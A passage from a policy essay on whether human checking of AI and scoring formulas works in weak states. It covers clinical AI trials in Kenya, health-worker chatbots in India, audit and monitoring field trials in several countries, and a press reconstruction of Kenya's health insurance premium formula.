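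In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a stricter test, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Most of them worked outside Penda, but three were Penda staff who had also worked on the first study, two of whom held stock options in the company. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was also compatible with no effect. The notes did improve. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that it judged the diagnosis or the treatment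 plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because in both the records improved and patients did about equally well with or without the tool. Korom and colleagues also asked patients how they were. With the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

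One reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failure was also too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that the tool would halve failures from 2% to 1%. Their results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions.

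Better notes may also have made the improvement in care look larger than it was. The panel judged what clinicians wrote, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better notes and even let them copy its suggestions into the record. When the researchers looked at particular treatments, they found little change. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. These groups were small, and Penda already audited its clinicians, which left less room for improvement. Even so, a ministry that assessed a similar tool only by reading files could easily overestimate what it had achieved.

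Clinicians in the trial also made the opposite mistake from the one in Lahore, by not fully following good advice. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, the panel rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Since so little of the advice was bad, most of these clinicians must have failed to fully follow good advice. Some may have had reasons that the record didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. But requiring people to look at a warning clearly doesn't make them act on it.

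Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool fell outside its remit. Ethics committees, an independent safety board and Penda's own quality team provided supervision instead. Agweyu and colleagues caution that results from one private urban network may not carry over to public or rural clinics. The trial also doesn't show how the software would perform if a ministry bought it without similar supervision.

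### Health workers who trust the answer

In rural India, much basic care depends on Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, village women with a few weeks' training. Their supervision is patchy, and expert advice can be slow to arrive. A chatbot that answers immediately is therefore attractive, but ASHAs have few ways to check its answers.

In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) gave such a chatbot to 20 ASHAs and 15 of their supervisors in Rajasthan for two months, then interviewed them and analysed the usage logs. The chatbot drew its answers from government handbooks and other doctor-approved material. If it found no answer there, it told the user so and forwarded the question to several supervisors. The ASHAs came to treat the chatbot as an authority, partly because it told them when it had no answer.

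Their trust in the chatbot was fairly reasonable. In an earlier pilot, field staff asked it 374 questions and judged 290 of its answers accurate, though 17 of these were incomplete. It said it didn't know in 75 cases, and only nine answers were wrong. Three of the nine reflected discrepancies in government documents, so an ASHA who checked them against an official handbook might have found the same mistake. The study doesn't show whether ASHAs would notice wrong answers, because the researchers didn't plant any to test them. The supervisors, who were supposed to supply the knowledge the chatbot lacked, worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for what they told it.

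In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 ASHAs four versions of a chatbot. All four gave the same medical advice, some of it wrong, but in different styles. One was neutral, one described what other ASHAs usually do, one told stories about fellow ASHAs, and one used the formal voice of the health department. The ASHAs liked the stories best and often trusted that version even when it was wrong. They liked the official voice least, but it made them pause and check. The difference was larger when the guidelines clashed with conditions in the village.

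If an agency decides which chatbot to buy by asking staff which version they prefer, it could therefore choose the one whose mistakes they are least likely to catch. But the study used written scenarios, and an ASHA who doubts advice in a research session may behave differently when her supervisor has sent it.

Explanations may not solve the problem either, because the people checking an AI system's decisions may not understand them. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) summarise two earlier studies of ASHAs. In the first, which predates today's chatbots, the women knew little about AI and often believed that it could not be wrong. In the second, researchers added simple visual explanations to an AI system's diagnoses, and many ASHAs misread the explanations.

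Sehgal and colleagues' study suggests how a tool can gain authority beyond its purpose. They worked with 20 ASHAs in 12 villages, using simulated phone calls, interviews and a chatbot for practising conversations about family planning. Several participants proposed using the chatbot on the job, to answer medical questions or to persuade a client's relatives by playing them its voice, though the designers had built it only for rehearsal.

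### Local skill or human checking in general

An experiment with specialists gives reason to doubt that better-trained people are all poor countries need. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran it from the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, and reported it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Almost half of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after their residency. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

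The system raised doctors' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, leading them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. When a doctor had started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, the sources made a large difference. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if none of the sources seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did.

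That fall from 92% to 35% is based on 48 decisions, and the doctors themselves rated whether each source was supportive, rather than being randomly assigned supporting sources. A doctor already inclined to switch answers may have read a source more generously, and the questions with persuasive sources may have been harder. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that citations cause doctors to give in, but it does show experienced specialists abandoning correct answers, apparently because of a feature that was supposed to make the system easier to check.

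Transparency seems to have both helped and harmed here. In cases where the system was right and the doctor wrong, the share of doctors who accepted the correction rose from 34% to 77% when a source seemed to support it. A citation helps if people can tell whether it supports the answer. That takes time and knowledge of the subject, and an official in a hurry may notice only that there is a citation.

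Skill offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for reading mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy among inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%, so even they were wrong more than half the time.

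Groups within one rich country also differ in how often they follow incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed it 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the American public. Cadets differ from the public in much more than their training, so the study can't show why they followed it less often.

The best evidence that officials can work well with an algorithm also comes from the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) is a randomised trial with child protection workers, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Giving workers access to an algorithm's predictions reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers directed investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the predictions mechanically. The paper's simulations suggest that workers and algorithm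 together would do better than the algorithm alone.

These officials may have done better than the many doctors who accepted bad advice partly because nobody planted errors in their trial, so it measured the benefit of mostly useful predictions rather than resistance to wrong ones. People may also add most when they have information the machine lacks. A caseworker may know a family's history, for example, and the doctors in Lahore did better than the AI where context mattered. Finding a flaw in a fluent answer is much harder using only the information the machine already had. If this second explanation is right, it strengthens the case for involving Kenya's village health workers in reviewing premiums.

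None of these experiments gave the same task to officials in strong and weak states, so they allow only an indirect comparison. The evidence suggests that people in general miss AI errors, and that skill reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The consequences may still be worse in a weak state, which has fewer auditors and judges who might later find an error that a caseworker missed.

### An official with a quota and a superior

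Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many of the studies that found this bias used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias also appeared in three studies where experts did something close to their real work, but the evidence for it was much weaker. A caseworker who will meet the family again has more reason to be careful than an online worker with no stake in the result.

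Other features of an office can make officials less likely to catch an AI system's errors. The Lahore doctors had about 12 minutes per case, slightly more than the 11 minutes of a typical consultation at Penda. An official with hundreds of files to clear may have two minutes for each. MedPath, which hosts the registration of the 2025 Lahore trial, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives for speed among the factors that can worsen automation bias in practice. The trial didn't vary any of them.

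The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An office adds this kind of work when it requires a report for every override.

The experiments also contain far more errors than many real systems produce, which can make human checkers look more useful than they are. For example, an official might catch half of the machine's errors but wrongly overturn 4% of its correct decisions. If the machine gets 500 of 1,000 cases wrong, as in the flawed half of the Lahore trial, the official fixes 250 errors and adds 20. If it gets only 50 wrong, the same official fixes 25 and adds 38, which raises the total from 50 to 63. Officials who rarely see a mistake may also stop looking for one. Better models would bring more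 offices closer to this low-error case.

A sample of 44 doctors is enough to detect a large average loss, but too small to show reliably who resists bad advice and why. The doctors were also volunteers who had completed a course on AI, and were probably more interested in the subject than the average clerk.

Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, these experiments mainly test whether people know enough to recognise an error. Their largest gap is that they hardly test whether people have the power to correct one. A doctor reading a vignette can reject the advice without asking permission or contradicting a minister who has promised parliament that the software works. Officials who defer to welfare software, as some in the Indian state of Telangana did, may miss its mistakes, or may see them and decide that correcting them isn't worth the trouble.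 Training could only help with the first problem, and the two look the same from the outside. An agency could start to tell them apart by slipping cases with known errors into officials' ordinary workload, then asking them in confidence which errors they noticed.

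## Field trials of audits, monitoring and disclosure in weak states

Unlike the doctors in these experiments, officials under scrutiny may lose money, a job or an election, and they can often fight back. Researchers have studied the effects of such scrutiny in large field trials in Indonesia, Brazil, India, Uganda and Afghanistan. Hardly any of these trials involved AI, but they provide the best causal evidence on whether scrutiny works where institutions are weak.

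The main advantage of field trials is random assignment. Governments that audit often may also have more money or cleaner politics, so if they do better than governments that rarely audit, the audits may not be the reason. In a trial, a lottery decides which villages, clinics or polling stations face extra scrutiny. If the groups are large enough, they should otherwise be much alike, and any later difference between them is probably due to the scrutiny. The 2026 trial in Nairobi's clinics also used random assignment, but it tested software that checks clinicians, whereas these trials test the effect of people checking officials.

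### Audits of village roads and town halls

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. In 2003, each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical grant was $8,800, more than a village's usual budget for a year, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Before building began, 283 of the villages learned that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

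After construction, engineers dug core samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each road contained, and surveyors collected local prices for materials and labour. Olken compared the results with the villages' accounts. About 28% of reported road spending was missing in villages that had not been promised an audit, compared with 19% in villages that had. Most estimates of the effect were eight or nine percentage points. One estimate for the road alone was about five points and could be due to chance, but the same method gave nine points when culverts and retaining walls were included.

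Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, when the engineers had already taken their measurements. Expecting an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on site.

Even so, almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. In one case they could find no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they had more to fear from their neighbours, who would hear the auditors read out the results at a public meeting. Elections seem to have strengthened this threat. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

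Some officials may have found another way to benefit, by hiring their relatives. The auditors didn't check who had worked on the road, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, rather than relatives being reliable workers, because there was no clear increase among other well-connected villagers.

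The engineers measured each road soon after it was finished, so the Indonesian trial can't show whether audits have a lasting effect. Brazil's audits can be studied over a longer period. Since 2003 the federal comptroller has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spend a week or two in each town checking what happened to federal money, and the comptroller publishes their report online and sends it to prosecutors, the police and the courts. By February 2015 the lottery had reached 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once.

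Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used audits from July 2006 to March 2013 to compare towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited towns, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly stored medical supplies or incomplete forms.

Legal sanctions seem to explain much of the reduction in corruption. An earlier audit made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction about 20% more likely, and about 35% more likely in towns that were the seat of a judicial district. Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against the risks. It attributes 72% of the reduction to the fear of legal penalties, and most of the rest to voters. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but legal action increased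 more where there was a court nearby, which supports the view that much of the effect depends on police and courts acting on the auditors' evidence.

In towns with a local AM radio station, each additional audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption by about 7.5%, while towns without local media showed no such effect. Although disclosure is usually meant to inform citizens, publicity seems to have worked here by warning other mayors.

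The Brazilian audits helped remove corrupt politicians, but Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the audits had little effect on corruption among bureaucrats, even though the law allowed for dismissal or prison. This matters for AI systems because bureaucrats, rather than mayors, usually enter the data and run the software.

In both countries a fairly capable national agency checked a weaker local government. Brazil's auditors are well paid, are hired through a competitive examination and work in teams, which makes them harder to bribe. The trials therefore show that scrutiny from a stronger body can restrain officials in a corrupt system, but they didn't test a country where the national audit office was as weak as the local governments it audited.

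### Time clocks and phone calls

Audits usually examine finished projects, while monitoring tracks officials as they work. Two Indian trials show that a lot depends on who controls the records.

Government nurses in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan were often absent from the small clinics they were supposed to run. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt to fix this in 2006. Seva Mandir, a local charity, put tamper-resistant time stamps in clinics, and nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. The rules were lenient. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and one who did so again could be suspended.

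The main comparison was between 33 randomly chosen single-nurse clinics with monitoring and 39 similar clinics without it. From May to October 2006, unannounced visitors found the nurse present on 59% of monitored days, against 30% in the comparison group. From November to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were, if anything, absent more often than the others.

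The official records hardly showed this decline. As nurses stopped coming, recorded absences stayed about the same but "exempt days" multiplied. On these days a nurse supposedly had other duties, such as a survey or an immunisation round, and only her supervisors at the local health centre could check whether she did. More machines also broke, and some looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer graphs of the rise in exempt days, but the exemptions continued. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the health administration had undermined its own scheme, which remained in force on paper.

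J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network behind many of these trials, concludes that such incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over them. This is slightly overstated. Some nurses were out vaccinating children, and they would have been penalized for doing their job if the time clock had allowed no exceptions. An exempt day is a simple form of human oversight, in which someone who knows the circumstances corrects a mechanical record. The problem in Udaipur was that no independent person checked the exceptions.

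Supervisors may also care less about the rule than its designers do. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a presentation on attendance monitoring in Indian health centres, reports that doctors' supervisors expected them to be present only half the time and ignored attendance when ranking staff. Monitoring brought some health benefits, but other forms of corruption increased.

The government of Telangana, another Indian state, had more success with monitoring by phone. In May 2018 it began handing out cheques to 5.7 million farmers, who needed the money before the monsoon. In a trial reported in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), the state's agriculture commissioner told 122 randomly chosen local officers that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers. The officers and their superiors would then receive a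 report on each officer's performance. The commissioner did not tell the other 376 officers about the monitoring.

Under those other officers, 83% of farmers eventually cashed their cheques. The announcement raised this share by 1.3 percentage points, so 7.8% fewer farmers went without their money. The share who received it before the monsoon rose 2.4 points from 69%. These effects are small, but each extra dollar delivered cost only 3.6 cents. Farmers with the least land gained somewhat more than average, and there was no sign that officers favoured farmers with phones.

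Almost all of the cheques had been cashed before anyone saw a performance report, so the officers must have worked harder because they expected to be judged. Muralidharan and colleagues say that monitoring like this should help only where politicians want better services, as they did in Telangana, where an election was coming.

The schemes differed in who could alter the evidence. A nurse's own superiors decided whether her absence counted, whereas the Telangana officers had no control over what farmers told a call centre or which cheques a bank had cashed. The schemes also ran for different lengths of time. The data on the Telangana cheques end in September 2018, less than five months after distribution began, and the Udaipur scheme also appeared very successful at that stage. Telangana's officers might also have stopped caring about the calls if they had faced them for years without rewards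 or penalties.

### What citizens do with information

Public audits and monitoring need officials willing to check other officials. Many reformers have hoped citizens could check them instead if they knew how badly a service was performing.

Olken tested this idea in the same Javanese villages. Village heads usually decide whom to invite to the meetings that review a project's accounts, and few people come without an invitation. In some villages, chosen at random, the researchers handed out 300 or 500 invitations, and in others they added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Serious responses, such as demanding money back or replacing an official, occurred at about 3% of meetings.

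The effects differed by type of spending and by who distributed the comment forms. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Villagers didn't know more about the wages, and if anything seemed better informed about the materials. More likely, workers came to the meeting to claim their own pay, while nobody gained enough from slightly thicker gravel to start a quarrel over it. Comment forms reduced theft only where schools distributed them, since village officials could otherwise steer the forms towards their supporters.

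Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without a promised audit. Where an audit was coming, the effect disappeared, perhaps because villagers left monitoring to the auditors. This would explain the weak average effect of participation, but the researchers proposed the explanation after the trial, so it needs a new test. If it is right, a government that uses both audits and citizen monitoring can't expect the full benefit of each.

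The most encouraging result comes from Uganda. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) describes a trial in which local organisations gave communities information about their health centre and helped them agree on improvements with its staff. The trial covered 50 health centres and about 5,000 households in nine districts, according to J-PAL's *Contrôle communautaire des services de santé de base au niveau local*. After a year, outpatient visits were 16% higher than in comparison communities, and the death rate among children under five was 1.7 percentage points lower. These figures come from the working paper, as summarised by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development.

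The information seems to have mattered. J-PAL's *The Power of Information in Community Monitoring* (2015) describes a follow-up in which communities given performance data concentrated on things they could change locally, such as absent staff and opening hours. Communities that met without the data asked for more help from the government or charities, which local staff couldn't provide. The gains in the original programme also lasted beyond the first year.

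A larger trial modelled on this one had much less effect. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, studied 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households in 16 districts. Eight and twenty months after the programme, patients were slightly more satisfied and treatment was slightly better, but the programme had no clear effect on the use of health centres or on child deaths overall. The trial also found little evidence that citizens had put more pressure on health workers, who seem to have responded directly to the information about their performance or to the feeling that someone was watching.

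The results may differ because health in Uganda had improved considerably by the time the later programme began, about ten years after the original. In the poorest areas, where child mortality was highest at the start, Raffler and colleagues did find fewer deaths. They also compared six studies of similar programmes and found that the effects tended to be larger where health was worse. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since a trial with 50 health centres is more likely to produce an unusually large result than one with 187. The paper came out in October 2026, but the programme dates from the previous decade, so its results may not describe Uganda today.

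The people who ran the later programme object that the trial tested only half of their idea. Their own account, *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, explains that the trial covered the first phase, in which villagers dealt with local health workers, but not the second, in which citizens took their demands to higher levels of government. The objection is reasonable, because a nurse can't order drugs that the ministry hasn't bought. But the second phase had no randomised comparison, so its effect remains unclear.

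These findings suggest two rough conditions for disclosure to citizens to work. The information must be about something that affects them personally, and the person they confront must be able to fix it. An overcharged household easily meets the first condition, but not the second if it can complain only to a village health worker.

### Photographing the vote count

All these trials took place in countries with a working government, even if parts of it were corrupt. Afghanistan, by contrast, was at war in 2010, and its presidential election the year before had seen violence and widespread fraud. Callen and Long tested a simple form of disclosure in the 2010 parliamentary election (*Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, 2015).

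Each polling centre posted its vote tally before sending the results on for counting. Officials could then change the results form at several points before the count. The researchers sent monitors to photograph the posted tallies and compare them with the corresponding later counts, as J-PAL explains. The researchers told officials at randomly chosen polling centres about the photographs in advance, so that the photographs could deter fraud as well as reveal it.

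According to an earlier version of the study, the trial covered 471 polling centres. The announcement reduced theft of election materials by about 60% and votes for candidates with political connections by about 25%. These are large effects for such a cheap measure in a country with hardly any reliable courts to punish fraud. However, the trial took place during just one election, and its results may not apply to the most dangerous areas, because monitors had to be able to reach the polling centres. According to The American Prospect, which cites a report in Slate, determined candidates turned to other forms of cheating.

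The tally was already public before anyone photographed it, but the photograph provided a copy that officials higher up couldn't alter. Right after each interview, agencies that use AI could similarly text the household the answers the interviewer had entered. The household would then have its own record if someone changed the answers later.

### Should the formula be secret?

So far, disclosure has at worst had no effect. Governments that score households with a formula have a stronger argument for secrecy, because people who know how the formula works can cheat it.

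The best-known example is Colombia, which in the 1990s began using an earlier version of its current poverty score to decide who could receive health insurance and other benefits. Households qualified if they scored below a cut-off. With honest scoring, the number of households at each score should change smoothly across the cut-off. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found a sudden break there, with too many households just below the cut-off. The break appeared when local officials received the scoring formula, and it was larger where the mayoral race was closer.

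Towns did not get the formula at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give. But it's hard to think of an innocent reason for households to cluster at exactly that point and time, and most of all where politicians needed votes.

The case for secrecy is still weaker than it looks, because the people who learned the formula were local officials, who had access to the scoring system and reasons to favour certain voters. Telling officials but not the public gives the formula to those best placed to misuse it. Secrecy hadn't kept politics out before officials learned the formula, either. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, in its earlier working-paper version, reports that interviews had already become more frequent around local elections. Researchers found the cheating because they could examine the scores. An agency could publish how many households received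 each score, without names, and let outsiders look for similar breaks.

Another response is to design a formula that people can't easily cheat even when they know it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a phone app like those lenders use to estimate whether someone will repay a loan. The app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to a formula.

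An ordinary machine-learning formula gives the most weight to whatever best predicted the outcome in past data. If people with high incomes often make evening calls, for example, the formula rewards evening calls. Once people know this, they make more evening calls, which then become a poor predictor of income.

The researchers therefore account for how hard it is to cheat. In a simple version, a formula adds *w* points for each extra call, and changing one's habits by *d* calls takes effort equivalent to ½*cd*² points, where *c* is higher for people who find the change harder. Someone who values each point equally will choose the *d* that maximizes *wd* − ½*cd*², which is *d* = *w*/*c*. This raises the person's score by *w*²/*c*. If *w* = 2, a person with *c* = 1 gains four false points and a person with *c* = 10 gains 0.4. Doubling *w* would quadruple both gains.

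Cheating makes the scores less accurate because some people can cheat more easily than others, so their scores rise for reasons unrelated to their income. If everyone cheated by the same amount, the agency could subtract it from every score. The new method predicts how people will respond to each possible set of weights, then chooses the weights that will give the most accurate scores once people have responded. This usually means relying less on behaviour that is easy to fake, even if it was the best predictor in the old data.

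To estimate how hard it is to change particular phone habits, Björkegren and colleagues offered participants money to change them and measured how much they did. When participants knew how the scoring worked, formulas built with the researchers' method performed better than standard ones. A government may therefore be able to publish a formula and keep most of its accuracy if it accepts somewhat weaker predictors.

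This wouldn't have solved the problem in Colombia. The method assumes that applicants have to change their own behaviour, and that some changes are expensive. It would make little sense, for example, to replace an iron roof with thatch to look poor and save on premiums. But a dishonest official who fills in the form can simply enter "thatch", and can fake any other trait the same way. Preventing that requires someone to visit a sample of houses and compare the roofs with the records.

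Agencies can also tell a household which answers raised its bill, and publish error rates for different groups, without giving interviewers the full list of weights in advance. Some people will still work out parts of the formula from their own results. Before an agency claims that secrecy is necessary, it should measure whether that does more harm than leaving everyone unable to contest a wrong score.

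### From missing gravel to wrong predictions

A wrong prediction is harder to detect than a missing road. To check whether a formula has overestimated a family's income, someone has to find out what the family earns, which in a village may include crops, occasional work and money from relatives. The Telangana calls took four minutes because farmers knew whether they had received a cheque. Families also know roughly what they earn, but they have a reason to understate it if their premium depends on the answer.

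This makes checking an AI system harder, but a sample can be enough. If interviewers could measure income well, interviewing 400 randomly chosen households would show what share the formula overcharges, to within about five percentage points. Checking whether the formula treats smaller groups fairly, such as widows or people in one remote district, would take many more interviews.

Fear of punishment is also less useful against prediction errors. A village head who bills for gravel that never arrived knows about the theft and can stop, but a statistician may not know that a formula overcharges the poorest households. Such errors are closer to mismanagement than to corruption, and Avis and colleagues found that audits in Brazil reduced corruption but not mismanagement. An AI audit would therefore need to lead to repairs, which require engineers and a budget.

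The trials apply more directly to the people around an AI system. Interviewers can enter false answers, managers can hide poor results and suppliers can exaggerate their product's accuracy. A call centre that doesn't understand the model could still phone a random sample of households, ask what their roof is made of and compare the replies with the database. As in Telangana, just announcing the calls might make interviewers more careful, at least for a while.

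Auditing one national formula is also cheaper than auditing hundreds of roads. But in Brazil, mayors became more careful after auditors visited a neighbouring town, and a national agency with the country's only formula has no neighbour whose audit could have that effect.

Complaints from the public may not put enough pressure on the agency either. Households can be expected to contest their own premiums but not the formula that sets them, just as Javanese workers fought for their own wages but not over the gravel. Someone outside the agency would have to collect the households' complaints and look for a pattern.

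## An audit of a deployed system: Kenya's health insurance premiums

Reporters from Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian looked for a pattern in Kenya's health insurance premiums without waiting for households to complain. They spent more than ten months rebuilding the Social Health Authority's formula and comparing its estimates with a government survey of what families consume. Courts were examining the same insurance scheme at the time, so Kenya's experience also shows what happened when people tried to get it changed.

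### How the answers become a bill

Lighthouse Reports traces the method to Margaret Grosh, a World Bank economist who helped formalise the proxy means test in the mid-1990s for countries where few households had reliable income records. Governments mostly use these tests to decide who gets a benefit, so an error matters only if it puts a household on the wrong side of the cut-off. Kenya instead uses the estimate to set a fee, so almost any error changes a household's bill.

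According to the authority (SHA) and the reporters, the calculation works like this:

1. Statisticians start with a 2021 government survey of 17,000 households, which recorded their traits, possessions and spending.
2. They work out each household's consumption per person, meaning the value of the goods and services it uses. People tend to report what they spend more accurately than what they earn.
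3. They take the logarithm of this figure, so that a few very rich households don't dominate the results.
4. They fit one linear regression for urban households and another for rural ones, using 43 traits. The regression finds the weight for each trait that makes the squared errors as small as possible overall.
5. When a new household registers, the software multiplies its answers by the weights, adds them up and converts the total back into shillings.
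6. SHA applies its 2.75% rate to the estimate. Since it bills households rather than individuals, it presumably multiplies the estimate by the number of people first.

The regression is log *C* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₃*x*₄₃, where *C* is consumption per person, each *x* is a trait and each *b* is a weight. Because the sum is the logarithm of consumption, each trait changes the estimate by a percentage. A weight of 0.1 for owning a radio would raise the estimate by about 10.5%, which is a larger amount in shillings for a well-off family than for a poor one.

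The weights can be hard to explain to the people paying. In Africa Uncensored's example of the Murang'a couple, mud walls add 126 shillings to their estimated income and a concrete floor subtracts 2,338. This looks backwards, probably because each weight compares a material with some baseline, such as tiles, among otherwise similar households. A clerk with the full list of weights could tell the couple which answers raised their bill but might struggle to explain why.

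Some errors in the formula's income estimates don't change the premium, because every family with an estimated income below about 10,900 shillings pays the minimum of 300. A family that earns 6,000 shillings pays 300 even if the formula estimates its income at 9,000. But 300 shillings is already 5% of what that family earns.

### Getting hold of the formula

The gazetted formula didn't list the traits, so in August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked SHA for the traits, the exact formula and the weights. SHA replied only after an order from the Ombudsman (formally the Commission on Administrative Justice), which oversees Kenya's access-to-information law. In November 2025 SHA sent ten pages that identified the survey, the formula and the traits, but not the weights.

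The Ombudsman got an answer within about three months from an agency that had ignored the press. But the answer was incomplete, and the order concerned the reporters' right to a reply, not whether the premiums were fair.

Leaving out the weights protected the formula less than SHA may have hoped. A regression of this kind normally has only one solution, so anyone with the same data, traits and method will get the same weights. The reporters got the survey from another state agency, the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics, which also gave them some data on possessions that was missing from its public files. This made up for much of what SHA had kept secret.

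They fitted the formula to 80% of the surveyed households and tested it on the other 20%. A formula tested on the same households used to build it can look accurate only because it fits their quirks.

### What the reporters found

The formula does pick up real differences in wealth. R-squared, the share of the variation in log consumption that a regression accounts for, was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. Lighthouse Reports says these values are broadly in line with proxy means tests elsewhere. They are also close to those in a working paper on the same survey, which had at least one author who was involved in SHA's system early on.

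The largest errors were at the extremes. The formula overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and got it right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. These figures are evidence for the first premise of the inequality argument, that errors fall disproportionately on poor people.

The reporters also calculated exclusion errors. Of the poorest 40% of households, roughly the share below the poverty line, the formula wrongly placed 39% above that group. Of the poorest quarter, it wrongly placed more than half above their group. Random selection would misplace 60% and 75% respectively, so the formula is considerably better than chance but still wrong very often.

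The premium has no poverty cut-off, so an exclusion error here means that a household gets a higher bill than it should. Whether it then loses its insurance depends on whether it can pay.

The formula was more likely to misjudge poor households that had electricity, consisted mostly of women, lived in a better-off county or had a head who had finished secondary school. These traits usually go with higher consumption, so the formula raises its estimate even for families that have them but consume little. One household in the survey was an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a who drank rainwater and sometimes skipped meals. The formula would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct premium, partly because they had a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational schooling between them.

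People keep their schooling, and often their radio, when a harvest fails. A formula built on such traits reacts slowly or not at all when a family becomes poor. Brian Lishenga, the private hospitals' chairman, similarly objected in Nation's *The good, the bad and SHA* that Kenyans move in and out of poverty too often for a means test to set their contributions.

### Why regression overcharges the poor

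Careless or biased officials could produce this pattern, but so can a regression built carefully and in good faith. Two neighbours might have the same kind of roof, schooling and radio, though one earns 10,000 shillings and the other 20,000. The formula gives both the same estimate, somewhere between their actual incomes, so the poorer neighbour pays too much.

The size of the effect depends on R-squared. Let *z* be a household's distance from average log consumption, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out households are). Least-squares regression makes its errors uncorrelated with its predictions, and from this it follows that, if the relationship is roughly a straight line,

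average prediction = *R*² × *z*

A rural household whose log consumption is 1.5 standard deviations below the average is poorer than about 93% of the others if the distribution is bell-shaped. With an R-squared of 0.46, the formula will on average place it only 0.69 standard deviations below, a gap of 0.81. Assuming that one standard deviation is 0.6, the gap in logarithms is 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486. Since *e*^0.486 is about 1.63, the household's estimated consumption is typically 63% too high, and so is its premium if that is above the minimum.

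The table applies the same calculation to other households, ignoring the minimum premium.

| Distance from average (standard deviations) | Typical error, rural | Typical error, urban |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +63% | +36% |
| −1 | +38% | +23% |
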